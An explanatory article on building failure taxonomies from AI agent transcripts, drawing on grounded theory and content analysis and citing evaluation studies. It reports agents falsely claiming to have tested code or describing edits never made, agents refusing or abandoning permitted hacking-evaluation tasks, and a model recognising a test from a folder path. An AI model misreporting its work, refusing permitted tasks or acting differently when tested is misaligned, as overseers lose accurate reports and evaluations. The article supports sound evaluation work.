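# Building reliable failure taxonomies from large volumes of AI model transcripts

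## What is a failure taxonomy, and why use social-science methods to build one?

A failure taxonomy is a defined set of categories for the ways an AI system goes wrong. Researchers build one by reading records of what the system did and sorting the failures they find. Most current work concerns agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps by running commands, calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Developers and government institutes test agents on large sets of tasks and usually report a pass rate, the share of attempts that succeeded. The tests also produce thousands of long records, and anyone who wants to know why attempts failed has to examine them.

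The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* includes an early case study of 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking exercises by agents based on nine models. Many of the transcripts were as long as a novel. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered the model provider's policy filter in 30%. Two agents called a tool in fewer than half their turns, although their instructions required a call every turn. A refusal lowers the pass rate as much as a failed attack does, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks the skill.

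Sometimes an agent fails because the test is faulty. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined τ-Bench Airline, where an agent handles customer service for an airline and another model plays the customer. They found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks, such as ambiguous instructions or a reference answer that broke the airline's policy. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some increase was inevitable because the search began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so the finding depends on the researchers' manual check that the tasks were faulty.

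Kirgis and colleagues argue that how an agent succeeds at a test matters because the test is meant to predict behaviour elsewhere, and they give a case where equal scores predict it badly. Two older models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did about equally well on the airline tasks, but simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking policy roughly four times as often.

Suppose a company runs a coding agent on 10,000 programming tasks, keeps the transcript of every run, and finds that 70% pass. An engineer reads a few transcripts and notices one that ends with the agent reporting that it has verified its work, though it ran no checks. The code happened to be correct, so the run counted as a pass. The engineer writes down "claims a check that was not done" and wonders how many of the other 9,999 runs contain the same problem.

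*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) reports that coding agents made unsupported claims of verification in about 4% of complete runs in one arm of an experiment and 6% in the other. These figures are rough because a single AI assistant reviewed the runs and could see the aggregate results while it worked. *AgentLens* (2026) notes that an agent can also pass an automatic check while skipping required validation or misreporting the final state.

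### Codes, codebooks and taxonomies

A transcript is the record of one run. It contains the instructions, the model's messages, any logged reasoning, the tool calls and their results. Other writers call it a trace, a log or a trajectory. In its guidance on testing agents, Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. An agent may finish by writing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

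*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) applied much the same distinction to a system of cooperating agents that announce their fixes to one another. Of ten announced fixes, four failed a check against the code. Ten claims from one system are too few to support a general rate, and two of them were hard to interpret. In both, the fix was missing from the file the agent had named, and the code alone was not enough to tell whether the agent had edited the wrong file or reported the wrong filename.

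A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system departs from its intended behaviour. It can occur in a run that passes, as in the engineer's example. Analysts track failure modes with codes, which are short labels they attach to a passage or a whole transcript to record what happens there. A code usually has to capture more than the surface action. *Where Do the Tokens Go* (2026), a study of agents that hunt for software vulnerabilities, coded 32,924 steps by their visible purpose. The same text search gets one code if the agent is testing a hunch about a vulnerability and another if it is only trying to locate a file.

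The codebook is the written list of codes, with definitions, rules for use and examples. The company's first draft of an entry might read:

> *Claims a check that was not done.* This label applies when the agent says in its last message that it has verified its work, but the transcript contains no test command.

A failure taxonomy is a codebook of failure modes arranged into categories. For example, a category such as "misreports its own work" could include a code for agents that describe edits they never made.

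### Where the categories come from

An analyst can write the categories before reading any transcripts. Agents plan, remember, act and check their work, so an analyst could sort the transcripts into planning, memory, action and checking errors. Applying existing categories is called deductive coding. It is quick, and it lets different teams compare their counts. Sometimes the task supplies a category. For example, the AI Security Institute had told its agents to call a tool every turn, so a turn without a tool call was already known to be a failure.

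Inductive coding instead derives the codes from what the analyst sees in the data. It is useful because agents fail in ways nobody listed in advance. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that announces a change of plan and then never makes it. The paper compares its own categories with an earlier taxonomy that divides failures by the part of the agent at fault. No single label in that taxonomy fits this failure, because it falls between planning and execution. Human experts had read about 500 transcripts per benchmark to produce the earlier taxonomy, which suggests that reading a lot of data is not enough if the analyst keeps using a framework the data don't fit.

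The engineer's failure is similarly hard to classify. In a list organised by parts of the agent, skipping the test would fall under "checking" and describing the work wrongly would perhaps fall under "communication", but the run is worrying because the agent did both.

### Finding categories and counting them

Reading transcripts is a form of measurement, and it can go wrong. Kirgis and colleagues address the objection that large-scale transcript analysis relies on language-model judges and convoluted rubrics, and so repeats the old problems at the level of the analysis. They answer that looking for one behaviour in a text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain how to tell whether the reading is any good. Social scientists have dealt with this question for decades in their work with interviews, field notes and newspapers. In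 *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists already study. Two social-science traditions matter most here.

Grounded theory is a method for developing concepts from data. In *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967), Glaser and Strauss complained that writing on sociological method dealt mostly with testing theories, and they set out a way to discover them. Glaser had described the method's central procedure in *The Constant Comparative Method of Qualitative Analysis* (1965). Each time analysts code an incident, they compare it with earlier incidents given the same code. When the comparison starts to produce ideas, they stop coding and write a memo on what the code seems to mean.

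In Glaser's example, nurses on hospital wards made remarks such as "He was so young" about dying patients, and he coded these as judgements of "social loss". Comparing the remarks showed that nurses saw some relevant facts at once, like age, and learned others later, like education, so their estimate of the loss could change. The engineer could similarly compare the run with no check to one where the agent tested its code, edited it again and then reported success. This comparison brings out a property that wasn't apparent from the first run alone, which is when the check happened relative to the last edit.

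Corbin and Strauss (1990), in *Grounded Theory Research*, describe three kinds of coding. In open coding, the analyst labels what they see. For example, several things a nurse does for a patient become "comfort work", which varies in type and duration. In axial coding, the analyst asks what conditions give rise to comfort work, in what context and by what actions nurses do it, and what follows from it. In selective coding, the analyst ties all the categories to one core category. Glaser rejected this version of grounded theory and published a reply subtitled *Emergence vs. Forcing*. *Grounded Theory as a General Research Methodology* recounts the split. The dispute matters for AI work because several agent taxonomies, including MAST (a taxonomy of multi-agent failures), are presented as derived from grounded theory, and Corbin and Strauss warned of researchers who claim the method after using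 only some of its procedures.

Content analysis, by contrast, aims at inferences from texts that other people can replicate. Krippendorff (1980), in *Validity in content analysis*, traces it to journalistic debates over the quality of the mass media. The researcher fixes the categories in advance and writes a codebook. It should be detailed enough that separate coders reach the same decisions from it, as Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023) explain in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*. The coders' agreement is the main test of the codebook, so they have to work separately. Krippendorff warns in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* that letting them discuss the instructions, or settle doubtful cases by consensus, produces deceptively high agreement.

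Taxonomy work needs grounded theory to find the categories and content analysis to count how often each one occurs, because neither works well for the other task. Glaser did not design grounded theory so that two analysts would get the same results from the same data, and he held that it cannot both discover a theory and test it. Analysts who are building categories choose the next material for what it might add to them, so how often a failure appears in the material they read is not an estimate of how often it appears in the whole corpus. Counting too early is also risky because, as Corbin and Strauss point out, someone who is busy counting may miss new kinds of event that matter more.

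*AgentRx* (2026) shows how the two can be used in sequence. Annotators read agent transcripts step by step, wrote a memo for each failure, and merged similar codes into categories as they went. They then froze the definitions, applied them to the remaining transcripts, and recoded the earlier ones with them. They coded one group of transcripts only under the frozen definitions. That group provides the cleanest test of the categories because the annotators hadn't used it to develop them.

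### Coders can agree and be wrong

Reliability is how consistently coders apply a code, and validity is whether the code captures what it is meant to capture. A code can easily be reliable without being valid, as the company's draft entry shows.

Suppose two coders independently apply that entry to the same 200 transcripts and mark the same 12. They agree perfectly. But in 3 of the 12, the agent had checked its work properly by running the program by hand, so its claim was true. And 8 of the 188 unmarked runs include a test command that doesn't support the agent's claim, because the agent edited the code after its last test or the command found no tests to run. The coders counted 12 cases, but they found only 9 of the 17 real ones.

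The coders applied the rule correctly, but the rule was bad. *Knowing When to Stop* has a better rule, which requires relevant validation after the final change to the source code. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, goes into more detail. It records whether the strongest check was a relevant test, an unrelated test, a manual check, only a build, or nothing, and whether the last test command passed, failed, or collected no tests.

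Comparison with a trusted standard would have exposed the problem. Krippendorff ranks such evidence of accuracy above agreement between coders, but he adds that trusted standards rarely exist, so most studies report agreement.

Pushing for more agreement can also do harm. Baden and colleagues argue that some texts support more than one reading, and that narrowing the rules until everyone agrees may make the results more reliable but less valid. In one task in *Knowing When to Stop*, for example, the agent had to deal with a deliberately broken link. An error from the link checker was therefore expected, and the output did not clearly show whether the intended behaviour worked, so the study left both runs of the task as unknown. I doubt that using a stricter rule to force an answer would have given a better one.

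### What the taxonomy is for

How good the categories and counts have to be depends on how they will be used. Kirgis and colleagues' first principle is that the purpose of an analysis sets its burden of proof.

A developer who wants to fix an agent may need only a few clear cases, because a later trial will show whether the fix worked. But the categories must separate failures that need different repairs. Lu and colleagues criticise the label "inefficient plan" because it lumped together kinds of inefficiency with different remedies.

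Someone checking an evaluation needs to determine reliably which tasks are faulty. In the airline study, language models proposed the suspect tasks and people then checked each one. An estimate that "about half" were faulty would not have been enough to decide which tasks to remove.

Comparing two systems is harder, because the coding has to be equally accurate for both and the difference has to exceed chance. The result can also depend on which part of a run is counted. In *Knowing When to Stop*, unsupported claims in the initial phase fell from 13 to 5 in 510 runs between the two arms. Over complete runs, including work the agents resumed later, they rose from 22 to 32, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.156).

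Safety claims that a failure happens need very different evidence from claims that it is rare. A few confirmed incidents are enough to show that an agent sometimes deletes a database. Kirgis and colleagues advise searching widely for such incidents, because people can easily discard false alarms by hand and missing a case is the more serious error. Showing that a failure is rare requires knowing how many cases the search missed. If the company's coders read 300 randomly drawn transcripts and find none in which the agent falsely claims to have checked something, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 100 of the 10,000 runs. That assumes the coders recognise every case. If they use the draft entry, which caught 9 of 17 cases, the upper limit is closer to 2%.

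## Which transcripts should be read, and what counts as one failure?

The annotators for *AgentRx* spent 62.5 hours on 170 failed runs, or about 22 minutes per run. At that speed, one person would need roughly two years to read the company's 10,000 transcripts, so the company has to choose which ones to read. It also has to decide what its coders should mark, because a long run can go wrong many times and that decision affects which categories look common.

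### What the transcript must contain

However transcripts are sampled, coders can't find a failure that left no trace in the logs. To apply the code "claims a check that was not done", a coder needs the agent's last message, the commands it ran, their output, and the order of commands and edits. The coder can't tell from the messages alone whether the claim is true. Without the output, a test command that found no tests looks like a real check. If a helper agent ran the tests and its log is stored elsewhere, an honest report looks like a false one.

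Kirgis and colleagues divide the record into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs include the task, the tools and any standing instructions to the model. They come from the benchmark, the model's provider and the scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools), so it can be hard to reconstruct what the agent saw. The outputs include the grader's instructions and decision as well as the agent's answer, because graders make mistakes too. Coders need more of this record for some codes than for others. The execution record may be enough to show that an agent did something skilful, but a coder who suspects cheating also has to know what the instructions prohibited.

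Tool output can reveal to a model that it is being tested. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions that this happened in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. AgentHarm's error messages contained a folder path that included the word "benchmark", and researchers noticed only later that this had revealed the test to the model.

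*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could tell from the opening part of a coding-agent run that the run could no longer succeed. The model identified 18.2% of such runs when it knew only the name of the task, and 28.8% when it also had the main requirements. For runs that failed because the agent had ignored a stated requirement, the figure rose from 3% to 22%. People reading complete transcripts may well do better, but they too need to know the requirement to see that the agent ignored it.

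Runs that crashed are a harder case. Zhao and colleagues planned 5,040 runs, but 1,197 ended abnormally or never finished. They excluded these, then kept only the 89 tasks with nearly complete results for all 21 combinations of model and scaffold, leaving 1,794 runs. This allows a fair comparison between systems, but the agent may have caused some of the crashes, and a taxonomy built from the remaining runs omits those failures. The company should at least record how many runs it dropped and why.

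### Random and stratified samples

In a simple random sample, every run has the same chance of selection, so the share of sampled runs with a failure estimates the share in the whole collection, with a calculable margin of error. But random samples are poor at finding rare failures. If a failure occurs in one run in a thousand, a random sample of 300 runs has about a 74% chance of missing it.

A stratified sample first divides the runs into groups, for example by model, task, length or score, and then draws at random within each group. This guarantees that the analyst sees some of every group, but the raw totals can mislead. Suppose the company reads 200 of its 3,000 failed runs and 200 of its 7,000 passing runs. It finds unsupported claims of verification in 30 of the failed runs (15%) and 4 of the passing ones (2%). The raw share is 34 out of 400, or 8.5%. That is too high, because failed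 runs make up half of the sample and only 30% of the collection. Weighting each group by its real size gives

0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 2% = 5.9%,

or about 590 runs. The same correction works when the chance of selection varies from run to run. If run *i* had probability π*ᵢ* of selection, it stands for 1/π*ᵢ* runs, and the estimated share is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ yᵢ/πᵢ.

Here N is the size of the collection, yᵢ is 1 if run *i* contains the failure and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum covers the runs that someone read. In the example, each failed run in the sample stands for 15 runs and each passing run for 35, so the total is again 30 × 15 + 4 × 35 = 590. The formula requires every run in the collection to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. A few cases can change the estimate a lot, since finding the failure in one more passing run would add 35 to the total.

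### Looking where failures are likely

When the aim is to understand the transcripts, Dubois and colleagues suggest reading a spread of lengths and scores, including runs that barely passed or failed, and tasks where repeated attempts gave different results. For agents, they add runs with tool errors, runs that came close to a message limit, and successes in suspiciously few steps, which may involve a shortcut. They also recommend oversampling rare but important material. If mental health crises make up 5% of a chatbot's conversations, they should make up more than 5% of the transcripts the analyst reads.

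They also point out that an analyst can cover more transcripts by reading only the beginning and end of some. For the engineer's code, the analyst would find the claims quickly this way but would still have to search the middle of each run for the check.

An analyst can follow most of this advice and still estimate frequencies. The company could search for runs that contain the word "verified" but no test command, read a random 100 of the matches and a random 100 of the other runs, and weight each group's results by its share of all runs. If the engineer instead opens the matches that look interesting, the company can't weight the results correctly, because nobody knows how likely each run was to be chosen.

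Glaser and Strauss's theoretical sampling goes further in this direction. The analyst reads and codes transcripts, then uses the emerging categories to choose what to read next. If the engineer noticed that some agents edit their code after the last test, they might look for more runs with a late edit, then runs where the agent admitted that it had not tested anything, and then tasks that came without a test suite. Each choice helps define the category's boundaries, and a random sample of the same size would probably contain few of these comparisons. But a theoretical sample can't show how common the failure is, and weighting can't correct this later, because each transcript's chance of selection depended on the engineer's ideas, which changed from day to day.

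The usual solution is to draw two samples. *ARCHER* (2026), a study of small language models on school mathematics problems, used a random sample to estimate the proportions of errors. It used a separate sample, stratified by correctness, need for tools and length of reasoning, to inspect failure modes.

*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) also separated finding failure modes from counting them, though less cleanly. Two researchers read 30 failed runs from a single dataset of book reviews and defined five failure modes. A language model then looked for those five in 196 failed runs, one for each pair of question and agent. Each pair counts once, whether the agent failed the question once or every time, so the resulting shares do not describe failed runs in general. A bigger worry is that all five modes came from one dataset and the model checked only for those, so it could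 not report new kinds of failure from the other datasets.

Reading every transcript avoids sampling error, but the order of reading still matters. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), researchers read all 900 transcripts by hand, one model after another. Someone who has just finished reading one model's transcripts will tend to see the same failure patterns in the next model's. The researchers went back to check earlier models for patterns found in later ones, which helps catch what they missed at first. Mixing the models' transcripts from the start would have reduced the influence of one model on the reading of the next more directly.

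### Reading some and searching the rest

The UK AI Security Institute's full case study covered 6,390 transcripts of hacking exercises. Nine models from two unnamed developers, A and B, each attempted every exercise ten times. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the right "flag" (a hidden string that proves the break-in worked), filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. The researchers closely read a selection of failed transcripts from ten tasks and noted what looked odd. They then measured the length and make-up of all the transcripts, and ran keyword searches and language-model scans on selected ones.

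Reading the transcripts revealed that one model, B4, was refusing tasks through the tool meant for submitting flags. Counts showed that about 30% of B4's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and that 95% of the agent's messages in them were refusals. B4 called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The 10% refusal rate in the AI Security Institute's short summary matches a different model, B5. Token counts also showed that two models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the researchers had set it to high.

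The failure modes differed between models. A4 kept switching between approaches, A1 wrote that it had exhausted every option, B1 repeated the same tool calls, and B2 and B3 became wordy and incoherent. These are useful leads, but they come from failed attempts at only ten tasks. Repeated attempts at one task are likely to go wrong in similar ways, so the researchers would have learned more about the collection by reading 100 transcripts spread over all 71 tasks. The institute acknowledges that it did not sample transcripts for its manual review in a way that could set bounds on how common each feature was.

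Dubois and colleagues' pipeline turns this kind of work into seven steps:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis.
2. Organise the logs in a database.
3. Explore them, by reading and by simple searches.
4. Turn the broad question into specific signals.
5. Build a scanner, which may be a keyword search or a prompted language model.
6. Validate it against human labels.
7. Use the results.

Their worked example begins with unexpectedly low scores on hacking exercises. The researchers read the transcripts and found that agents sometimes declined a step as too dangerous or stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others that were worded differently, so they wrote a language-model scanner with four grades of refusal. To validate the scanner, they advise sampling runs it did not flag as well as runs it did, since only the unflagged runs can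 contain refusals it missed.

The pipeline works better for studying one behaviour than for an open search for categories. In the example, everything except refusal drops out at step four. Someone building a taxonomy would have to return to the exploration step repeatedly. The authors suggest including an "other" category in the scanner, which is one way to find out when that is necessary.

### Why passing runs belong in the sample

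The engineer's first example was a run that passed, so a sample of only failed runs would have missed it. Passing runs also provide a comparison, as the log analysis in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers carried out 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks and had a language model search the logs from four of the benchmarks.

An earlier version of the paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), reports an analysis of all 2,184 transcripts from the specialised agents on those four benchmarks. The analysis found that the airline agent's file of worked examples contained questions from the benchmark itself. Dropping that benchmark left 1,634 transcripts for the study of failures. The model looked for violations of instructions, tool failures, obstacles in the environment, self-correction, verification and cheating.

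On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, 97.7% of failed runs were flagged for tool failures, but so were 100% of the successful runs, where success meant solving at least one part of the task. Someone who read only the failed runs might conclude that tool failures were the main problem.

Obstacles in the environment looked far more important on AssistantBench, where agents look things up on the web. The model flagged them in 56.4% of failed runs and 2.3% of successful ones. Much of that gap follows from the definition, though, because the rule applied to runs that ended without a final answer, which can hardly succeed. The definitions also varied between benchmarks. "Verification" meant consulting a second source on AssistantBench and writing and passing a test on SciCode, so its rates on the two benchmarks are not comparable.

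Human reviewers checked 31 to 49 flagged runs on each of three benchmarks and agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags. They did not check unflagged runs, on the grounds that missed cases are much harder to verify in long transcripts. The true rates could therefore be higher than reported, by an unknown amount.

### Messages, steps, transcripts and incidents

A coder can label a single message, a step (usually one piece of reasoning and the action that follows), an incident (all the steps that belong to one failure), or the whole transcript.

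The AI Security Institute's figures show why the unit has to be clear. The Institute reported refusals as a share of transcripts but resignation as a share of messages. On tasks that no model solved, three models suggested that the task was impossible, or asked the user for help, in 20% to 60% of their messages. Whenever an agent sent a message without a tool call, the scaffold prompted it to continue. So an agent that gave up early could produce hundreds of resigned messages in one run, which means the percentage partly measures how early agents gave up.

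Small units are often easier to code. The institute's scans were more reliable on single messages than on entire transcripts. But some codes can't be applied to a single message. Dubois and colleagues considered stopping their scanner at the first refusal and decided against it, because an agent may refuse and later comply. To apply the code "Claims a check that was not done", the coder also has to read the whole run to establish that the check is absent.

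Another drawback of steps is that they vary in size. In *AgentRx*, the median run had 36 steps for a customer-service agent and 3 for Flash, a system that diagnoses faults in cloud services. Each Flash step contained about eight smaller steps.

*AgentRx* counted as a failure any point where the agent did not make progress toward a correct outcome. Under this broad definition, its annotators marked 295 failures in 44 runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents that browse the web and handle files. That is 6.7 per run, compared with 1.3 for both Flash (55 failures in 42 runs) and the customer-service agent (52 in 39).

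Repetition partly explains why Magentic-One looks five times as error-prone. One of its runs has 22 marked failures. In nine of them, the browsing agent fails to find information for the right date, and in at least eight, the coordinating agent persists with a plan to send an email. A coder who counted each repeated problem once would have marked two failures there instead of at least seventeen.

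Incidents are probably the best unit for describing what went wrong, provided the codebook defines when an incident ends. The company might count repeated marks as one incident until the agent changes its approach. The share of transcripts with at least one incident is a simpler measure of frequency, because the total number of transcripts is known.

### Every failure, the first, or the one that decided the run

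Suppose the company's agent has to repair a function that reads dates, and the instructions say that the day comes before the month. At step 3 the agent edits the wrong file, but it notices and undoes the change at step 5. At step 9 it writes code that puts the month first. At step 12 it runs a test command that finds no tests, and at step 14 it reports that all tests pass. The run fails. Three common rules give different labels:

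| Rule | Label |
|---|---|
| Mark every failure | Edits the wrong file (step 3); ignores a stated requirement (step 9); claims a check that was not done (step 14) |
| Mark the first failure | Edits the wrong file (step 3) |
| Mark the first failure from which the agent does not recover | Ignores a stated requirement (step 9) |

If the company allowed only one label per run and chose either of the last two rules, the count would omit the engineer's failure.

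Marking the first failure is easiest for coders because they don't have to judge what would have happened otherwise. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking tasks, used a language model to mark the earliest step where the agent did something clearly wrong. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77 on whether there was a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was, where 1 is perfect agreement.

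However, first mistakes are often harmless. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful coding runs had recovered from at least one error. Some failed runs also have no single identifiable mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures* calls these diffuse failures and excludes them from its analysis of first mistakes, so a taxonomy based on first mistakes would leave them out.

*AgentRx* uses the third rule and calls the chosen step the critical failure. Its example is a Magentic-One run from Who&When, an earlier benchmark that records which agent and which step caused a failure. Who&When marks step 3, where the browsing agent could not access the documents it needed. But the coordinating agent later handed the job to a file-handling agent, which downloaded a document. At step 33 the file-handling agent tried to open a file at a path that did not exist, and the run never recovered, so *AgentRx*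 marks that step instead. This assigns the failure to a different agent and changes its category from not following instructions to inventing information.

*AgentRx* presents this as a mistake in the earlier label, but step 3 could still be the decisive step under the definition in *Who Broke the System?* (2026). That paper defines the decisive step as the earliest one where replacing the agent's action with the ideal one, then letting the agents continue from there, turns a failed run into a success. If the browsing agent had obtained the documents at step 3, nobody would have needed the file-handling agent, and the run might have succeeded. A step can therefore be decisive even if an agent later recovers from the problem that occurred there.

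That definition is clear but hard to apply. Someone has to know the ideal action, and because agents behave partly at random, a rerun may succeed by luck. K can also be empty if two separate errors would each have ruined the run.

In practice, coders rely on conventions. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), for example, counts a repeated flawed strategy at the step where it began, and normally treats the first three steps as exploration rather than error. These conventions are reasonable, but they affect any finding about how soon agents go wrong.

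Zhao and colleagues had annotators record three steps for each of 1,184 failed runs: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. The medians were steps 7, 12 and 16, respectively. In one run, a command to change folders failed silently at step 2. The agent then built an entire website in the wrong folder, and no error message appeared until step 23. An annotator who used the first visible sign would have recorded a problem with version control. The researchers specify that "unrecoverable" means only that the agent did not recover in the run they observed.

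Their results also suggest that the critical-failure rule doesn't suit the company's purpose. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success based on fabricated evidence, and 84% of this fabrication began at or after the point of no recovery, when the critical failure had usually already happened. A passing run, such as the engineer's first example, has no critical failure to mark. The company's coders should therefore mark every incident in both passing and failed runs, note whether the agent recovered from it, and separately mark the critical failure where there is one.

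## How do notes on transcripts become a codebook?

The company's coders have a sample of runs and a rule to mark every incident, but no categories yet. They get categories by writing short notes as they read, comparing the notes, merging and splitting the codes, and grouping what remains. Then they write definitions, freeze them, and go back over the runs they read before the definitions existed. The order is looser in practice, because coders often return to their notes when they reach a hard case while writing definitions.

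### Notes tied to a step

An open note should let someone else find the evidence. It needs the run, the step, the words or output that prompted it, and a short code that stays close to what happened. The annotators for *AgentRx* recorded a step number, a concrete code and a reason each time they saw a failure. The company's coders might write these six notes:

| Run | Evidence | Open code |
|---|---|---|
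| 212 | Last message: "I have verified the fix." No command ran the code. | says verified, ran nothing |
| 1840 | Step 14: "All tests pass." The test command at step 12 found no tests. | counts an empty test run as a pass |
| 3077 | Last message: "Tests pass." They passed at step 20, but the agent edited the code at step 23. | edits after the last test |
| 4519 | Last message: "All tests pass." The output at step 31 lists two failures. | reports failing tests as passing |
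| 5260 | Last message: "I also updated the settings file." The log contains no such edit. | describes an edit it never made |
| 6904 | Last message: "I could not run the tests here." No test command appears. | admits it did not test |

The codes describe behaviour without explaining it. A code such as "Pretends to have tested" would assume an intention that these runs don't establish. The agent in run 6904 reported honestly, but the note on it is still useful because it gives an example of what doesn't count as this failure.

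The table separates the evidence from the coder's interpretation of it. *Memoing in qualitative research* (Birks, Chapman and Francis, 2008) reports Glaser's warning that notes written directly into the data can blur the line between what a participant said and how the researcher interpreted it. The coder's interpretation can also be missing. The published *AgentRx* annotations have one field for what happened and another for why it belongs in its category. In the run with 22 marked failures, the entries for the browsing agent have the same sentence in both fields, so a later reader can't tell why the annotator counted the missing information as a failure to follow instructions.

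In *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025) compare open coding to keeping a journal. They advise developers of AI products to annotate at least 30 transcripts themselves before looking at suggestions from an AI agent. In *Automating Error Analysis*, Husain (2026) adds that a common mistake is to write the scoring rubric before looking at any data.

After writing each note, the coder compares it with earlier notes that have similar codes, which is Glaser's constant comparison. Comparing runs 212, 1840 and 3077 shows that in all three, the agent made its claim without a test result for the code it was handing over. One run has no test command, one has an empty test and one has an outdated test. Run 4519 is different because the agent had a result that contradicted its claim. The failure is therefore making a claim without a test result for the code, and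 a missing test command is only one form of it.

### Merging, splitting and grouping

Coders should merge two codes when the difference between them doesn't matter for the taxonomy's purpose, such as when the same repair would fix both. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns against a single category of "reasoning failure", which would lump together bad plans, badly executed plans and misread results.

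By this test, runs 212, 1840 and 3077 can share the code "claims a check that was not done". The company could address all three by making the agent run the relevant tests on its final code before it reports. That change would not help with run 4519, where the tests ran but the agent misreported the output, so "reports a failed check as passed" stays a separate code.

Coders need to split a code when it hides a difference that matters. If they had first labelled both run 212 and run 6904 "skipped the tests", they would have grouped a misleading report with an honest one.

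Lists of codes tend to grow. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) observed people using Attune, a tool in which a language model scores cases against criteria that the user can edit. One participant added the patient's age to a criterion about blood loss after noticing that blood loss is more serious in children. Another added criteria for opening hooks and grammatical errors after reading some essays. Participants seldom deleted criteria at this stage, and the ones they deleted were too specific, redundant or overlapping. The study observed only a few users, but transcript coders are in a similar position. New cases prompt them to add codes but not to remove any, so it makes sense to set aside time for merging.

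Next the coders group their codes into categories, which is part of axial coding. Lu and colleagues gave a language model instructions for this step, with an example that groups the codes "orients by scanning", "orients by repository anatomy" and "maps workspace before acting" into the category "initial spatial orientation". They required each category to be specific enough to differ from the others and abstract enough to apply beyond one run. The company might group its two codes about checks with "describes an edit it never made" in the category "misreports its own work".

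Husain and Shankar call this grouping "axial coding" and say it is the most important step. Corbin and Strauss's fuller version also looks for a category's conditions and consequences, and it is worth the company's time. For example, if most unsupported claims came from tasks whose tests take longer than the agent's time limit, a longer limit might reduce those claims. The company would not learn this from a list of categories with counts.

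### Writing an entry

MacQueen, McLellan and colleagues (1998), in *Codebook Development for Team-Based Qualitative Analysis*, set out a layout that many researchers still use. Each entry has a label, a short definition, a full definition, rules for when to use the code, rules for when not to use it, and examples. It also helps to include a near miss, which is a case that looks as if it belongs but doesn't. The company's second version of its entry could look like this:

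| Part | Entry, version 2 |
|---|---|
| Label | Claims a check that was not done |
| Short definition | The agent reports a check that it did not carry out on the code it handed over. |
| Full definition | The agent tells the user that it tested or otherwise verified its work, but the transcript contains no relevant check that ran after the last change to the source code. A check can be an automated test or a manual run of the program. |
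| Use when | No check ran; the test command found no tests; the check covered unrelated code; or the agent changed the source code after its last check. |
| Do not use when | The agent says that it did not test. The check failed and the agent says it passed (use "Reports a failed check as passed"). A helper agent may have run the check, but its log is missing (use "Cannot tell"). |
| Clear example | Run 212. The agent says "I have verified the fix", and no command ran the code. |
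| Near miss | Run 8105. No test command appears, but after its last edit the agent ran the program by hand on the input that used to fail, and it says so. |

Coders can keep the short definition in view while they read and turn to the full one when they are unsure. The rules for when not to use the code matter most in borderline cases, because they direct the coder to the neighbouring code.

*AgentRx* also turns its definitions into a checklist of yes/no questions. For "invalid invocation", a badly formed tool call, the coder checks whether the agent attempted a call with actual arguments and whether the tool reported an error in the call's format. The coder then confirms that the main cause was not a network fault or a blocked login, since those belong to other categories. When two coders disagree, they can look for the question they answered differently.

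A checklist can also exclude cases that the short definition seems to include. The short definition of "Invention of new information" covers unsupported claims, including the one in the engineer's first run, but the checklist excludes that run. One checklist question is whether the agent relied on the claim to choose an action or reach the failing conclusion. The answer is no, because the run passed and the false claim came in the last message. That criterion makes sense for a scheme designed to explain failed runs, but it means the company could not use the category for its own purpose.

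### Memos

The codebook contains the current rules, and memos explain how the rules came about. In a study of nurses taking degrees, Birks and colleagues sorted their memos into operational, coding and analytical ones. A team building a failure taxonomy will mostly need memos on codes, hard cases and decisions.

A memo on a code records what the coder currently thinks the code means, how its cases vary, which other codes are close to it, and what to look for next. Birks and colleagues began such memos by asking what was going on in a group of data and answering with one "definitional statement". One of theirs starts, "I now have a new/enhanced view of nursing as a profession". After comparing the first three runs in the table of notes, the company's coder might write, "The agent had no result for the code it handed over."

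For a hard case, the memo identifies the run and step, quotes the evidence, and gives the argument for each code that might apply. It ends with a provisional label and the information that would settle which code applies. If several memos concern the same boundary, the definition probably needs work. Jarmak recommends a similar record for judgements about what caused a failure, including the reviewer's name, their confidence, and the alternatives they considered.

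A decision memo records the old rule, the new rule, the case that prompted the change, the options the team rejected and the transcripts to recode. It can also cover changes in procedure. In the Borneo study, the researchers used one memo to explain a switch from interviews to focus groups. They already had plenty of interview data and some preliminary categories, and thought participants might be more comfortable in a group.

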